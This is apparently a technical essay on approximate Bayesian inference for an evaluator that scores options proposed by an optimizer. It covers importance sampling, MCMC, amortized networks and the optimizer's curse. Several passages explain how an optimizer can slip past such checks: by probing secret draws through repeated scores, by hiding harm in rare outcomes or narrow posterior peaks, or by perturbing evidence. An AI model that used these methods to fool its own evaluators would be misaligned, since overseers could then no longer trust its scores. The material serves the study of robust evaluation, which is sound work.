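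Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, proposed a check that draws samples from q and computes the importance weight p(z, x) / q(z) for each. If q leaves out part of the posterior's tails, a few samples near the edge have huge weights. The check fits a curve to the largest weights to estimate k̂, which measures how heavy their tail is. The approximation is close if k̂ is below 0.5, usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. For the correlated example, the theoretical value is 0.9, so the check should flag it. Evaluators can also use smoothed versions of the weights to reweight the samples and correct their estimates.

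The check measures q's overall fit to the posterior, using only points sampled from q. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its probability in one peak and 20% in another. If q fits one peak perfectly and misses the other, all the sampled ratios are equal and k is 0, the value for an excellent fit. Reweighting has the same weakness. In the correlated example, 10,000 samples from q have less than a 1% chance of including any whose sum exceeds 3, so the corrected probability of harm would almost certainly still be zero.

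k̂ also may not reflect the error in a particular quantity. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), a study of exploding stars, found k̂ ineffective for judging its distance estimates. Yao and colleagues offer a second check, which simulates many datasets from the model and tests whether the estimate of a chosen quantity is biased on average. This check can target the quantity an option depends on, but it only shows how the approximation performs on average. In a model of leukemia data, one coefficient passed because its errors canceled out across simulated datasets, although the fit strongly underestimated it on the real data.

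Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, instead bounded the errors in the estimates. They first showed that the KL divergence can't bound these errors, because it can stay below 0.12 while the exact variance is any number of times larger than the approximate one. Their bounds use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ε and an option's payoff changes by at most L per unit change in the variables, the inference gap is at most L × ε.

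This bound holds for every such option at once, so it still applies after an optimizer has searched through them. But an optimizer that can raise the stakes can also raise L, and a payoff that jumps at a threshold has no finite L. The bounds can also be loose. On a standard model of treatment effects in eight schools, the bound on the distance was 15 when the error in the means was 0.14.

The computed bound also depends on quantities that the evaluator estimates by sampling from the approximation. Huggins and colleagues advise checking k̂ first and not trusting the bound if k̂ is above 0.7, but an approximation that misses a peak can pass that test. In the example with peaks at 0 and 3, if q matches the larger peak exactly, the ratios are all equal and the estimated bound is zero, even though q's mean is off by 0.6.

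## Sampling and the outcomes a finite sample misses

An evaluator can score each option by its average payoff over states sampled from the posterior, instead of fitting a simple distribution to the posterior. In the alarm example, about 1,540 of 10,000 exact posterior draws would be faulty machines, and the estimated payoff of full load would usually be within a point of its exact value, −6.9. The samples also preserve the posterior's correlations, which a factorized fit would lose. But sampling from a posterior is intractable in general, and even exact draws can miss a rare outcome that determines whether an option is worth taking.

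### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from an easier distribution, q, and corrects for the difference:

1. Draw n states from q.
2. Give each state a weight, which is its posterior probability divided by its probability under q.
3. Multiply each state's payoff by its weight and take the average.

If the evaluator knows the posterior only up to a constant factor, it divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n.

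A good q can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair coin flips is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so direct simulation would take about 65 quadrillion trials to produce one success. If the simulated coins land heads 90% of the time, more than half the trials succeed, and the weights correct for the bias. About 500 trials then give the probability to within roughly 10%.

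Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) samples from q are necessary and sufficient to estimate expectations under the posterior p, provided the log weights stay fairly close to their average. Variational inference usually minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), so a good variational fit can be a poor choice of q.

To estimate the probability of a rare event, one replaces p in the formula with p restricted to that event. For the 90 heads, the divergence is then only about 1.7 nats. (The paper prints a required sample size of about 10²⁸ for this example, but its own formula gives about 5.)

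The divergence tends to grow with the number of variables. Suppose each of 100 independent variables is true with probability 0.7 under the posterior and 0.5 under q. The divergence is 8.2 nats, and its exponential is about 3,700. With 1,000 such variables, the divergence is 82 nats, which requires about 5 × 10³⁵ samples.

It is also hard to tell when the sample is too small. A common practice is to estimate the variance of the average from the samples and stop when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for any tolerance, this criterion will very probably be met by a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem, even though some problems need far more samples. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but they also give an example where this check fails. Suppose q is uniform over a million states, and the posterior puts half its probability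 on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Every other state has a weight of about 1/2, so the sampled weights are all equal until the sample includes the special state. A sample of 10,000 misses that state 99% of the time, and an option that is harmful only in that state then appears safe, although its probability of harm is 50%.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

MCMC doesn't need a q that resembles the posterior. It takes a random walk through the states, designed so that in the long run the time spent in each state is proportional to its posterior probability. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, describe the standard version, Metropolis–Hastings:

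1. From the current state w, propose a random move to a state z, usually nearby.
2. Divide the posterior probability of z by that of w. If the proposal rule favors one direction over the other, correct the ratio for this.
3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to z. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio, or else stay at w.
4. Repeat, discard the early part of the walk, and use the remaining states as samples.

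The intractable sum p(x) appears in both posterior probabilities and cancels in the ratio, so each step needs only the prior and the likelihood.

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is nearly independent of its starting state. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) defines it as the first time at which the distributions reached from any two starting states differ by at most 1/4 in total variation.

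Mixing can take a very long time when the posterior has separate peaks. In the earlier example, 80% of the probability is in a peak at 0 and 20% is in a peak at 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the chain moves by at most 0.2 per step, it must reach at least 1.3 before it can cross the midpoint at 1.5 and leave the larger peak. That is 6.5 standard deviations from the peak's center, and the chance of being that far out at any given step is about 1 in 25 billion. A chain that starts in the larger peak therefore has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of leaving within a million steps. If an option gains 10 in the larger peak and loses 100 in the smaller one, its exact value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, but an evaluator with samples only from the larger peak scores it at +10.

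Starting many chains in different places may find both peaks, but the share of chains in each peak then depends on where they started, not on the posterior probabilities. Proposing jumps of length 3 would solve the problem, but choosing that length requires already knowing where the peaks are.

### Fast and slow mixing

MCMC is provably fast on log-concave posteriors, in which the logarithm of the density never curves upward, so they can't have separate peaks. Logistic regression with a Gaussian prior has a log-concave posterior. The condition number κ is the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature of the log density, and measures how stretched the peak is. *Log-concave sampling* (2018) analyzed a version of Metropolis–Hastings that uses the slope of the density to choose its proposals. With d variables, the algorithm reaches a total variation error of δ in a number of steps proportional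 to κ × d × log(1/δ), if it starts from a distribution that overlaps well with the posterior. Because the error appears inside a logarithm, making it a thousand times smaller adds relatively few steps.

Newer methods depend even less on the number of variables. Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, report that the fastest known sampler, given the location of the peak, needs a number of density and slope evaluations that grows more slowly than any power of d when κ = 2 and the error is fixed. They also prove that the number must grow faster than any power of log d.

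Without log-concavity, the number of queries needed to sample can be exponential in d. He and Zhang (2025) proved this in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, even for smooth densities with limited spread. They place a small ball of extra probability in one of exponentially many locations, and a sampler has to check nearly all of them to find it. The ball can be small enough that missing it causes a total variation error of only 1%, which still matters if an option's losses there are large enough. When d is small and fixed, a method in *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) needs a number of queries that is only polynomial in the other parameters.

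Tempering, the usual remedy for separate peaks, raises the density to a power β between 0 and 1, which flattens the peaks and makes them easier to leave. Parallel tempering runs chains at several values of β and sometimes swaps their states, so the chain at β = 1 can move to a peak visited by a chain at lower β. Woodard and colleagues proved that parallel tempering mixes in polynomial time for Gaussian peaks of equal width.

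Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009) proved in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* that parallel tempering can take exponential time on two Gaussian peaks of different widths, whatever values of β are used. Flattening shifts probability toward the wider peak. Suppose there are 50 variables, and each peak has half the posterior probability, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. At β = 1/2, the narrow peak has only about 3 parts in 100 million of the probability. The flattened chains almost never find it, and the other chains can't cross to it. Swaps between chains may still succeed often enough that practitioners would usually conclude the chains are mixing well.

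A narrow peak is an explanation that requires many variables to have specific values. An optimizer that can influence the evidence has reason to confine the harm to such an explanation.

### Checking convergence

People who use MCMC often start several chains in different places and check whether the results agree. Disagreement shows that the chains haven't converged, but agreement is weaker evidence that they have, because they may all have missed the same peak, and a chain's history doesn't show a peak it never visited.

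Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient convergence test can be reliable on all chains. The tester receives the chain's transition rule, its starting state, a proposed number of steps t, and a correct upper bound on the mixing time. It only has to distinguish chains that are close to the posterior by step t from chains that are still far from it after several times as many steps. This is at least as hard as every problem in the complexity class SZK, and complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in SZK have no polynomial-time algorithm. If the tester must check convergence from every starting state, the task is at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution. Without a bound on the mixing time, it is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

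Better checks are possible on simulated data. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) extends bidirectional Monte Carlo to posterior sampling. The method draws a state from the prior and then draws evidence x from the likelihood for that state, which makes the state an exact draw from the posterior given x. Chains that move gradually from the prior to the posterior give a lower bound on log p(x), on average, while chains that start at the exact draw and move back to the prior give an upper bound, also on average. The average gap between the two bounds is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the exact posterior and the distribution of the approximate samples.

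Starting a chain from an exact posterior draw, which is possible with simulated data, can reveal a peak that ordinary chains miss. If the peak has 20% of the posterior probability, the exact draw will land in it a fifth of the time. Exact draws aren't available for real evidence. Grosse and colleagues offer a protocol for judging whether results on simulated data are relevant to a real dataset, but evidence influenced by an optimizer may not resemble anything in the simulations.

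### Rare outcomes

Suppose the sampler returns 10,000 independent draws from the exact posterior. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will be missing from the sample about 90% of the time, since 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. If an option loses 10 million in that outcome and gains 10 otherwise, it has an expected value of about −90. If many evaluators each drew their own sample, about nine in ten would score the option at +10, and most of the others would see the outcome once and score it at about −990. The average of their scores would be about right, but each evaluator has only one set of draws.

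A sample without any harm does limit how probable the harm can be. After n clean draws, we can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3/n, which is 3 in 10,000 here. An evaluator that used this upper limit would value the option at about −2,990 and refuse it. But it would also refuse a safe option with the same stakes, because the two samples would look identical. It would need about 3 million clean draws to accept either.

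### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Recent research on language models has looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with less computation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular rare token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to only about 65,000 runs.

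One approach was importance sampling, with q shifted toward inputs that favored the target token. The other, activation extrapolation, recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from them. The better extrapolation method split each record into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and paired every first part with every second part, which turned n records into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

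Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function believed to be one-way. One can still estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the function as random. Extrapolation can work in such cases, although its assumptions can be wrong.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. The paper adapted multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into stages. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million can be divided into eight stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the one before. At each stage, the method keeps the samples closest to the event, copies them, and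 uses MCMC to vary the copies. Splitting was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but extrapolation did better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty. The heavier penalty suits an evaluator facing an optimizer, because the optimizer gains from options whose risks the evaluator underestimates.

Models that choose their outputs at random can also fail rarely on a single fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations, samples from that version, and reweights the results. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train a change to the model's weights that makes the rare event more common. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion,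 their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically accurate to within a factor of about 16. The main danger is that the altered model concentrates on a few of the ways the event can happen and neglects the rest, which usually makes the estimate too low.

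Researchers can check these methods only on events whose probabilities they can establish independently. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a stated distribution lead to severe behavior, including in proprietary models. Its estimates agreed closely with plain sampling where both were feasible, but the paper did not validate its estimates for much rarer behavior.

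An optimizer that chooses its own prompts doesn't follow the stated distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every input some probability. But if only one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely prompts is bad, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰, far below any probability in these experiments.

### Reused and fresh draws

Choosing among options makes even moderate risks easy to miss. Suppose 1,000 options each carry a 1% risk of harm, and the evaluator checks each with its own 300 independent draws. The chance that an option's sample contains no harm is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so about 49 options pass by luck, and an optimizer can submit one of these. If the evaluator takes another 300 draws for the chosen option after the choice, it detects the risk 95% of the time.

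Reusing one set of draws for every option takes less computation, and it is safe if the options are fixed before the draws are made. With payoffs between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 3,500 draws are enough to score a million such options, all to within 0.1 of their exact values, with 95% confidence. This guarantee fails if the optimizer has access to the draws, because it can then propose an option that is harmless in every sampled state and harmful in all others.

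An optimizer that sees its scores can exploit the evaluator's draws even if they are secret. Suppose the evaluator scores every option on the same 1,000 secret draws, and there are far more than 1,000 possible states. The optimizer submits 1,000 options whose value in each state is 1 or −1, decided by a coin flip. Their true expected values are all about 0, but chance makes their scores vary by about 0.03. The optimizer reverses the values of every option with a negative score, then builds a new option that has value 1 wherever most of the adjusted options do, and −1 elsewhere. The new option's true expected value is also about 0, but its expected score is about 0.58 because it combines the little that each earlier score revealed about the draws.

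Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem, in which each new question can depend on earlier answers. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced one of its main techniques, adding a little random noise to each answer so that it reveals less about the sample. With n draws, an evaluator can then accurately score on the order of n² options, even if each option depends on all the earlier scores. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman showed that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can do much better in general.

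Fresh draws avoid the limit because earlier scores can't reveal anything about them. The evaluator waits until the option is fixed, draws a new sample with randomness the optimizer can't predict, and discards the sample afterward. Under certain conditions, this protects against an optimizer with any amount of computing power.

Hoeffding's inequality requires losses to be bounded. If the payoffs of full load have a range of 110, the inequality gives a requirement of about 4,500 draws to be 95% confident that full load isn't overrated by more than 2 points. If the range is 10 million, the requirement rises to about 37 trillion draws.

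The evaluator also has to account for retries. An option with a 1% risk has a 4.9% chance of passing a test of 300 fresh draws, so an optimizer that can resubmit it has about an even chance of success within 14 attempts. If the evaluator allows 1,000 submissions and requires about 985 clean draws for each, the chance that any option with a risk of 1% or more passes is at most 5%. The required number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The evaluator can allow unlimited retries by making the test gradually stricter, for example by limiting the error probability for submission number t to 0.05 / (t × (t + 1)), because these probabilities add up to 0.05.

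Finally, the draws must come from the exact posterior, or very close to it. If an MCMC sampler always starts in the same peak of the posterior and can't leave, rerunning it with new random numbers only produces more samples from that peak. When harm depends on the secret behind a one-way function, no efficient evaluator can draw from the exact posterior.

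## Neural networks trained to output posteriors

MCMC has to start again for every new observation, which can be too slow for an evaluator that scores thousands of options. Amortized inference avoids this by training a neural network once, on simulated data, to return an approximate posterior for any observation almost immediately. But the network is accurate only on average over observations from the simulator, so it may be inaccurate on those an optimizer supplies.

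### Training on simulated pairs

The most direct version, neural posterior estimation, works as follows:

1. Draw the unknown quantities, θ, from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with θ to produce an observation, x.
3. Repeat this many times, often 100,000 or more.
4. Train a network q(θ | x) to give the true θ in each pair a high probability, by minimizing the average of −log q(θ | x).

In the alarm example, a million simulated machines produce about 58,500 alarms, of which 9,000, or 15.4%, come from faulty machines. If the network outputs a fault probability of q after an alarm, its average loss on those cases is −0.154 ln q − 0.846 ln(1 − q). The loss is smallest when q is 0.154, so the network learns the exact posterior without anyone applying Bayes' rule. This method is a form of simulation-based inference, which is used for models that a computer can run but whose likelihood may have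 no usable formula.

Simulation also makes it easier to minimize KL(p‖q), which is hard in variational inference because it requires averages over the exact posterior p. Each simulated θ is an exact draw from the posterior given its own x, so the training loss measures the average KL(p‖q) over simulated observations, up to a constant. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, note that a flexible enough network minimizes this loss only if it outputs the exact posterior for every observation the model can produce. Real networks can come close on ordinary data. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) found amortized inference as accurate and precise as MCMC on models of human cognition.

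### What a small average error allows

Suppose a trained network has an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the exact posterior. Because the divergence is never negative, its average over a set of observations with total probability s is at most 0.01 / s. For a set with a probability of one in a million, the average can be as high as 10,000 nats.

Much smaller errors are enough to change a decision. If the network returns 5% for the fault instead of 15.4%, the evaluator accepts full load, but the error is only 0.075 nats. A network with an average error of 0.01 nats could make an error of this size on 13% of observations. Returning 0.01% is an error of about 1 nat, which the same average would allow on 1% of observations.

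Training does little to correct the network's output for the rarest observations. If a set of observations has a total probability of one in a million, 100,000 simulations have only about a 10% chance of including any of them, and observations that the model can't produce never enter the loss. Testing the network on fresh simulations rarely or never includes these observations either. An optimizer that can shape the evidence may be able to produce such an observation every time.

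### One network for every observation

An amortized posterior can be wrong because its family of distributions is too simple, or because a single network has to produce the distribution for every observation. A variational autoencoder trains one network to generate data and another to infer the hidden variables behind each item, using the evidence lower bound as its objective. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured the two errors separately by comparing the inference network's output for each image with the best distribution in the same family, which they found by optimizing for that image alone. The approximation gap is the divergence from the true posterior that remains after this optimization, and the amortization gap is the extra divergence from using the shared network.

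| Images | Family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Factorized | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Handwritten digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Factorized | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified color photographs | Factorized | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Simplified color photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

These networks were small by current standards, so the sizes of the gaps are mainly of historical interest. But the results show that most of the error may remain even with a more flexible family. A larger inference network helped more. With the factorized family, it reduced the amortization gap on images of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. However, the inference networks overfitted, so they were less accurate on new images than on training images.

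Cremer and colleagues found that the approximation gap was small partly because the generating network had learned to produce posteriors that fit the chosen family. A scientific simulator doesn't adapt in this way, so the choice of family may matter more for simulators.

### Small changes to the evidence

Gloeckler and colleagues tested whether small changes to an observation could produce badly wrong posteriors. They trained networks on six tasks: a linear Gaussian model, a predator–prey model, a model of a neuron's voltage, a generator of handwritten digits, and two models of epidemics, one spatial. For each of 10,000 new observations, they searched for the small change that moved the network's posterior furthest in KL divergence. They compared the effect of these changes with that of random noise of the same size.

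A large change in a network's posterior can be correct, because the exact posterior changes too. Suppose a quantity has a standard Gaussian prior and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Moving the measurement by 0.1 shifts the exact posterior by about one of its own standard deviations, a divergence of about 0.5 nats. In the linear Gaussian task, Gloeckler and colleagues could calculate the largest change an attack could cause in the exact posterior, and attacks on most well-trained networks caused changes close to that size.

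In the other five tasks, the chosen changes to the observation moved the network's posterior several orders of magnitude more than random noise did. The network often became confident in the wrong values. Simulations run with those values matched neither the original observation nor the altered one.

For three of these tasks, Gloeckler and colleagues also used MCMC to estimate the exact posterior. In the handwriting and predator–prey tasks, the exact posterior barely changed under attack while the network's changed drastically, so the network's change was an inference error rather than a correct response to new evidence. The result was more mixed for the simpler epidemic model, where attacks also changed the exact posterior substantially, but the network's posteriors often looked arbitrary. One altered observation in this task showed infections rising again after the epidemic had nearly ended,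 which the simulator can't produce.

Some of the vulnerable observations came from parameter regions with plenty of training data, so rejecting unusual parameter values would not prevent these attacks. The most effective attacks also differed between networks trained on the same simulator, which suggests that they exploited the networks more than the underlying model. Even so, averaging ten networks gave little protection. Adding random noise during training didn't help much either.

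The attack maximized the change in the posterior, not the score of an option. An optimizer that maximizes the score would search for changes that lower the posterior probability of harm, and the experiments didn't measure how often that search would succeed.

### A smoother network and its costs

To make the network less sensitive, Gloeckler and colleagues added a penalty based on the Fisher information matrix, I, which measures how quickly the output posterior changes with each part of the observation. For a small change δ, the divergence is approximately

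KL ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ

The penalty is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is at least as large as the sensitivity in the worst direction. Computing the penalty doesn't require searching for an attack at every training step.

The penalty greatly reduced the effect of attacks on all six tasks. It also worked on a simulator of three connected crab neurons with 31 unknown parameters. After an attack, predictions from the penalized network's posterior still matched the data, while those from the ordinary network's posterior did not.

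Training on 100,000 simulations took 250 seconds with the penalty and 60 seconds without it. Two defenses that generate attacks during training took 770 and 2,790 seconds. The penalty also made posteriors broader and somewhat less accurate on unaltered data, but at moderate settings it improved robustness a lot and reduced accuracy only slightly.

A broader posterior can be less cautious. As the penalty grows, the network relies less on the evidence, until it returns the prior for every observation. In the alarm example, it then gives a fault probability of 1% even when the alarm sounds, so full load scores +8.9. An optimizer couldn't manipulate this evaluator's posterior by changing the evidence, but the evaluator would accept every machine whose alarm is sounding.

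### Matching simulated and real data

Amortized inference can also fail when real observations differ from simulated ones. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to correct this by training the network to summarize both kinds of data in similar ways. It requires real observations, but not the true parameters behind them. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions. One minimizes a statistical distance between the summaries of real and simulated data, and the other trains the network to produce summaries that a second network can't classify as coming from one or the other.

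In one experiment, the network had to reconstruct handwritten digits from blurred images. When two rows of each image were black, the adversarial version reduced the error from 0.33 to 0.17 on a normalized scale. When the digits came from a different collection, so that the prior was wrong, both versions did worse than an ordinary network, whose error was 0.25. The best result with adaptation was 0.31.

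The method discards features that distinguish real data from simulated data, which helps when those features are contamination. In a simpler experiment with contaminated data, both versions of the method were more accurate than the model's exact posterior. But when the prior is wrong, the discarded features may be the evidence that would correct it. The method therefore targets a different posterior from the exact one, and getting closer to the truth can widen the inference gap.

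In the simpler experiment, the adversarial version also failed badly when the noise was greater than the model assumed. Tests on simulated data alone would have missed this failure, because it still performed well there. If the simulator rarely produces the sign of harm, the adapted network may have learned to ignore it, and an optimizer could benefit from that.

### Networks that read a whole dataset

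Prior-fitted networks extend amortization from one model to many. Engineers draw many synthetic datasets from a prior over ways of generating data, and train a network to predict hidden labels in each dataset from the labeled examples. The network then approximates the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the predictions of all possible models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. TabPFN, a widely used prior-fitted network for tabular data, was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). It can make predictions for a new table without further training.

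*α-PFN* (2026) notes that prior-fitted networks can accurately approximate some familiar Bayesian models, including Gaussian processes. But these networks too are trained to minimize an average loss, in this case over synthetic datasets. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) shows that a mismatch between the network's prior and the real process can also bias estimates of causal effects. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) lists where and how such networks represent Bayesian structure among the open problems, so inspecting a network cannot yet replace testing it.

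In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues attacked the second version of TabPFN by altering the records it had to classify. The changes had to be small and realistic. For example, a salary could not become negative. The attack reduced the share of positive cases that TabPFN classified correctly from 59.7% to 9.0% on credit data, from 97.1% to 25.2% on phishing links, and from 70.7% to 30.8% on intensive-care records.

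Those attacks used full access to the network and its examples, but others needed neither. On the credit data, records altered to fool a different model reduced the share of positive cases that TabPFN classified correctly to 9.9%. Many conventional models were also vulnerable, so the weakness isn't specific to prior-fitted networks. However, the most robust conventional model still classified 52.6% of the positive credit cases correctly under direct attack. Replacing some of TabPFN's examples with attacked records raised its own result on the credit data to 41.2%. The experiments counted wrong labels and didn't compare the predictions with an exact posterior, so they can't separate computational errors from errors in the prior.

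Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied data that had changed without an attacker. A version of TabPFN designed for changing data didn't solve the problem. Across 14 datasets, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate on the changed data. They proposed an alarm that briefly retrains the network's output layer to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of ordinary, labeled examples. These goals conflict when the batch is ordinary. If the network can do both unusually well, the data has probably changed.

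With suitable fixed settings, 99 calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm goes off on at most 6% of ordinary batches. The proof that it detects changes covers only severe ones. The proof's main condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues checked it, although the alarm often worked in practice. Because the alarm judges whole batches, it would probably miss a single manipulated record in an otherwise ordinary batch.

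### Language models as Bayesian predictors

A language model can also make predictions from examples in its prompt without further training, and some researchers have proposed that it does this by implicit Bayesian inference. One test of this proposal is whether the model's forecasts drift in a predictable direction. A Bayesian forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of the possible forecasts after the next observation. For instance, the fault probability after one alarm is 15.4%. A second alarm has an 18.1% chance of sounding and would raise the fault probability to 77%, while silence would lower it to 1.9%. The weighted average of these two outcomes is also 15.4%.

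Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes applied this test to several language models in 2024 and found violations, which is evidence that those models weren't exact Bayesian predictors. Current models are far more capable and might do better. Even a perfect result would not show that a model has a suitable prior, since exact Bayesian inference passes the test with any prior.

*TabMGP* (2025) uses TabPFN's successive forecasts to build a posterior over unknown quantities. This would be the ordinary Bayesian posterior if the forecasts were exactly Bayesian, but TabPFN's forecasts are only approximately Bayesian.

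### Repairs at run time

An evaluator can use extra computation to correct the network's posterior for a given observation. This is hardest when the network has wrongly ruled out a region. For example, a network might give the fault a probability of one in a billion after an alarm, when the exact probability is 15.4%.

**Importance reweighting** can correct a network's posterior, just as it can correct a variational one. Gloeckler and colleagues mention that Dax and colleagues used it in 2022 to identify and correct poor posteriors in astrophysics. It needs a likelihood that the evaluator can calculate, which many simulators don't provide. It also doesn't reliably detect a region missing from the network's posterior. Here, 10,000 draws from that posterior have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a fault.

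Taking a tenth of the draws from the prior instead would solve the problem in this example. Those 1,000 draws would include about ten faulty machines, each with about 180 times the weight of a sound one, and the corrected fault probability would be about 15%. If the missing region were also very unlikely under the prior, these draws would probably miss it too.

**Extra training** can reveal a region that the network has wrongly ruled out when the simulator supplies the true parameters. About 15% of simulated alarms come from faulty machines, and each of these alarms would add about 21 nats to the loss of a network that had ruled out the fault. Adversarial training searches for altered observations with a high loss and trains the network on them, but it finds only errors its search can reach. Gloeckler and colleagues also point out that adversarial training changes the target to a posterior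 for data an attacker has altered. An optimizer can then search the retrained network for new errors.

For a real observation, nobody knows the true parameters, but the network's answers can still be checked for consistency. Mishra et al. (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, turn such checks into a training loss. The prior times the likelihood, divided by the exact posterior, equals the probability of the evidence, so it must be the same for every possible state. For the alarm, it is 0.0585 for both a fault and no fault. If the network returns a fault probability of 5%, the results are 0.18 and 0.052, and the mismatch reveals an error without showing the correct answer. In their initial experiments, inference stayed accurate even on data far from anything in training. If the network's posterior misses a region, the check can detect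 this only by testing states there, so states drawn from that same posterior would not reveal the error.

A short MCMC run that starts from the network's output can correct the shape of a peak the network has found, but it usually can't detect a separate peak. Starting some chains from the prior gives a better chance of finding one. Gloeckler and colleagues did this to obtain their reference posteriors, running 100 chains for each observation.

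Running that many chains for every option would lose amortization's speed advantage. An evaluator could instead use the network to rank the options and run the chains only for those it is about to accept. To choose one of 1,000 options, it would first run the chains only for the top-ranked one. If the results lead it to reject that option, it has to check the next, and an optimizer that submits many flawed options can make this search long. The chains may also miss a narrow harmful peak, and the evaluator would then accept the option.

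## How selection turns approximation errors into overestimates

An evaluator that ranks many options and accepts the top one tends to accept an option it has overrated. This happens even if its errors average zero and the optimizer has no information about them. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the evaluator's score for each has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three scores is then 0.85 on average. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) takes this example from a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect.

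### The winner's error

The proof compares the winner with the truly best option. The winner's score is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its error, the score minus the true value, is at least as large. The scores don't affect which option is truly best, so the best option's error averages zero, and the winner's error must average zero or more.

If the options are equally good and the errors are normal, the winner's average error is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 options, about 2.2 for 40 and about 4.5 for 200,000. It grows slowly because large normal errors are rare, and it is smaller when some options are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) considers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The winner's average error is 0.54 standard deviations if neighboring options differ by one standard deviation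 of the error, and 0.21 if they differ by two. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a faulty simulation.

Errors that affect all options equally do less harm. Suppose two options are equally good, and each is as likely to be scored too high as too low by a fixed amount. The winner's score is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if the errors are always the same, in which case there is no bias on average. An evaluator that misjudges the price of oil may misjudge every oil field in the same direction, which has little effect on which field it ranks highest.

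### Shrinkage

An evaluator with the exact posterior and a correct model needs no correction, because its score is already the average true value given the evidence, and comparing it with other scores doesn't change that average. The curse affects scores that are unbiased in a different sense, in that they average out to the true value when that value is held fixed. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy of treating each score as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior over true values.

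If the true values are normal with mean m and variance τ², and the errors are normal with variance s², the corrected score is

corrected score = m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (score − m)

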